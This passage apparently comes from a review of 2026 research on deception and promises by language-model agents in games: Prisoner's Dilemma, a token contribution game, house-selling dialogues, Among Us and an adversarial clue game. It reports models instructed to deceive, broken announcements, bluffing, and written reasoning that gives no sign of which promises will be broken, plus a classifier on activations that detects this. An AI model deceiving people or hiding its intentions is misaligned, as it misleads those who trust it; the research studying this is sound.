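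The user in these experiments was a formula, and the researchers tested only one model, in a game that gave it a reason to exaggerate, so the results don't show how often assistants exaggerate without one. The results do help explain why the advisers' exaggeration was harmless and this agent's was not. On a long scale, a sender can add the same amount to every number and keep them in order, but with only two possible reports, exaggerating means giving the same answer for hard tasks as for easy ones.

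### Promises before play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In theory, a promise to cooperate is uninformative if they play only once, because each player wants the other to believe it, whatever they plan to do. If they play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile and promises informative. But repeated games usually have many equilibria, so the theory doesn't determine how honest a player should be.

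Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of a game while exchanging messages. The researchers reversed 10% of the moves at random, so a player couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. They instructed some players to be benevolent, some to deceive, and the rest only to seek a high payoff. They measured how much each player's message revealed about its next intended move.

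| Player | Information about the next move (bits) | Promises of cooperation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.50 | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 1% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 | 84% |

The deceptive player promised cooperation before 89% of its defections and 75% of its cooperative moves, so a promise gave its partner almost no information about its next move. But a low score isn't in itself a sign of lying. A player that always promised to cooperate and always did would score zero, because its next move was never in doubt. A player that always did the opposite of what it said could score as highly as an honest one. Only the last column distinguishes these cases.

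In the two-player game, messages helped neutral players recover from accidents. After both defected in a round, their chance of returning to cooperation was 22% with messages and 9% without. But messages helped deceivers in a four-player game where everyone shared a resource that somebody had to maintain. With one deceiver among three benevolent players, messages raised the deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each benevolent player's from 2.14 to 1.38. The victim in the two-player game could punish the deceiver by defecting, but players in the larger group couldn't exclude the deceiver from the shared resource.

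Because the deceptive players were following instructions, these results show how deception affects a group, not how often a model would choose to deceive. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, and it perfectly separated promises the model was about to break from those it meant to keep. The model's written reasoning did not indicate which promises it would break. However, the classifier used activations from the moment the model named its move, so it may have detected the chosen move rather than an intention to deceive. The model meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in this test.

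Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six single-round games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its real move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who would gain if everyone else kept to their announcements. Models broke their promises in 73% of cases where doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, 38% where it would benefit them at the group's expense, and 28% where it would help the group without benefiting them.

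The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. The other players' announcements were also only text in the prompt, and nobody acted on the model's assigned announcement. In one of the games, three players each have five tokens, and the total contribution is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. A player who announces five tokens and contributes none keeps 5 and receives 2.5 fewer from the shared pot, so contributing nothing is the best move whatever anyone announced. A model that ignored the announcement would make the same choice as one that deliberately broke its word.

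The models' explanations suggest that they often break promises without realising it. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated 20,428 broken promises for signs that the player knew it was breaking its word. For most of the nine models, the majority of broken promises showed little or no sign of this. An explanation can leave out what influenced a decision, so these ratings do not prove that the models had forgotten their announcements.

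For some models, messages seem mainly to make play more stable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four repeated games. Players changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, more often than if they had tossed coins, and 18.9% of the time with messages. Payoffs were also higher with messages. But the frequent switching occurred even in a game where one move is always better, so these models were playing badly to begin with. The measure also ignores whether the messages were true, so a player who promised to cooperate every round and always defected would count as perfectly stable.

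### What the listener ends up believing

Unlike a promise, which can be compared with a later move, a seller's remarks about a house have to be judged by their effect on the buyer. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this effect as belief misalignment, which is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up, per statement. Of their measures, this one best matched their human ratings.

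The score depends heavily on the listener. Suppose a seller calls a small house spacious, and the buyer had thought small and large equally likely. The literal buyer from the earlier example then gives "small" a probability of 0.1, so the distance from the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the remark scores 0.40. A buyer who knows that this seller calls half of the small houses spacious gives "small" a probability of 1/3, so the distance rises only to 0.67 and the score is 0.17.

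Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener, which in their dialogues was a language model with no instruction to be suspicious. This assumption makes sense for estimating the harm to trusting users. But under it, the budget advisers' predictable exaggeration would also count as misleading, even though a receiver who knew the habit could correct for it.

The researchers found that ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. In two sizes of Llama 3.1, it lowered the score when the model played a nutritionist but raised it when the model was selling a house. The larger model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the housing task. They then trained the smaller model on that task, using the score as a penalty.

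| Model, housing task | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against the score | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The last method cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard instruction-trained model. Abdulhai and colleagues say it did so without significantly reducing performance, but average task reward fell by about a quarter. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues removed about half of the misalignment with almost no loss of reward, which may make it a better choice for some uses.

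The researchers used the same kind of score to train the model and to test it, so some of the improvement might come from quirks of the score. One possible quirk is that the score is divided by the number of statements. A seller who leaves a buyer 0.6 further from the truth scores 0.2 after three statements but only 0.1 after six, so talking more can lower the score without leaving the buyer better informed. A test with human buyers, or one that measures the total change in belief, would show whether this matters.

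Nobody can calculate the best thing to say in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to kill the rest of the crew without being voted out. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2. The players deceived mostly through vague or hedged statements and told few outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure. Impostors won most of the games, but deception had no reliable link to winning. Without a best message for comparison, it's hard to say whether the impostors deceived badly or whether better deception would also have made little difference.

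### When the best choice is also the obvious one

*Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) presents a game simple enough for exact answers. The sender knows which of 100 pairs of objects is correct and picks one clue from a menu of three to six. A literal listener then guesses the pair. An adversary, which also knows the answer, sees the clue and argues for the wrong pair that the clue makes most plausible.

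One number, the persuasion budget β, sets the adversary's strength. If the clue gives the truth a probability L and its strongest rival a probability M, the chance that the listener guesses correctly is

L / (1 + M(e^β − 1)).

With no adversary, β is 0 and the sender should make L as large as possible. As β grows, the ratio of L to M matters more. Suppose one clue gives the truth and its strongest rival 0.4 each, while another gives the truth 0.3 and no rival more than 0.1.

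| Clue | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 0.4, strongest rival 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Truth 0.3, strongest rival 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The second clue becomes better once β exceeds 0.81. Huynh checked 200,000 items and found that a large enough budget changes the best clue in 18.2% of them. A sender who wants the listener to know the truth must therefore sometimes give up a clue that works well on a neutral listener.

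The experiment was meant to show whether language models make this change. Huynh gave seven small models 108 items in which the presence of an adversary changes which clue is best, first with no mention of the adversary and then with one of two descriptions of it. The descriptions changed each model's choice on 30 to 77 of the items. The scoring involved no randomness, and repeating the original prompt reproduced every choice.

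However, on all 108 items, the best clue against a strong adversary was also the clue that fits the right pair best when the sender ignores every other pair. A model that had predicted the adversary's behavior would choose the same clue as one that had never considered the listener. No analysis of the choices could distinguish these two explanations, even with a larger sample of similar items.

The models' choices also changed where the adversary should have made no difference. On 142 other items, the same clue is best at every budget, yet the descriptions still changed each model's choice on 41 to 104 of them. On the main items, a neutral sentence in the same place changed 14% to 37% of choices, and the descriptions had a clearly larger effect in only 3 of 14 comparisons. Many of the changes in choice could therefore have been reactions to any change in the prompt.

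Huynh recommends checking for this kind of overlap before testing any models, which requires only the game's own calculations. The designer lists the simple rules a model might follow, works out what each would choose, and keeps the items on which the strategic choice is different. Finding usable items may be difficult. Huynh's full collection has 36,464 items where the adversary changes the best clue, but the strategic and obvious choices differ in only 2,748 of them. In all of those, the obvious clue and the best clue for a neutral listener are almost equally good by Huynh's measure, so the scale for placing a model's choice between them doesn't work.

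The same check would improve some of the other experiments. In the token game, researchers could run each case with and without the line about the model's announcement. If a model contributed nothing both times, its broken promise would be weak evidence of its attitude to promises. The Confidence Game already includes a useful comparison. An agent with a secure reputation should bluff equally often however much it values the future, but the model bluffed more when today's fee mattered more, which showed that it was mistaken about the user.

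The adviser test needs a receiver whose responses sometimes make it a mistake for the adviser to add the bias to its request. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the treasury announces that it will spend 0.2 on any request below 0.5 and 0.9 on any other. If the project needs 0.40, the official would like 0.52 and does better with 0.2 than with 0.9, so requesting 0.52 is a mistake because the treasury would spend 0.9. If the project needs 0.48, the official would like 0.60 and does better with 0.9, which a request of 0.60 would get.

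| Adviser | Request when the project needs 0.40 | Request when it needs 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the exact figure | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Always adds its bias | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Maximises its payoff | Anything below 0.5 | Anything from 0.5 up |

The first adviser gets the small budget for both projects, and the second gets the large one for both. Only the third gets the small budget for the first project and the large one for the second.
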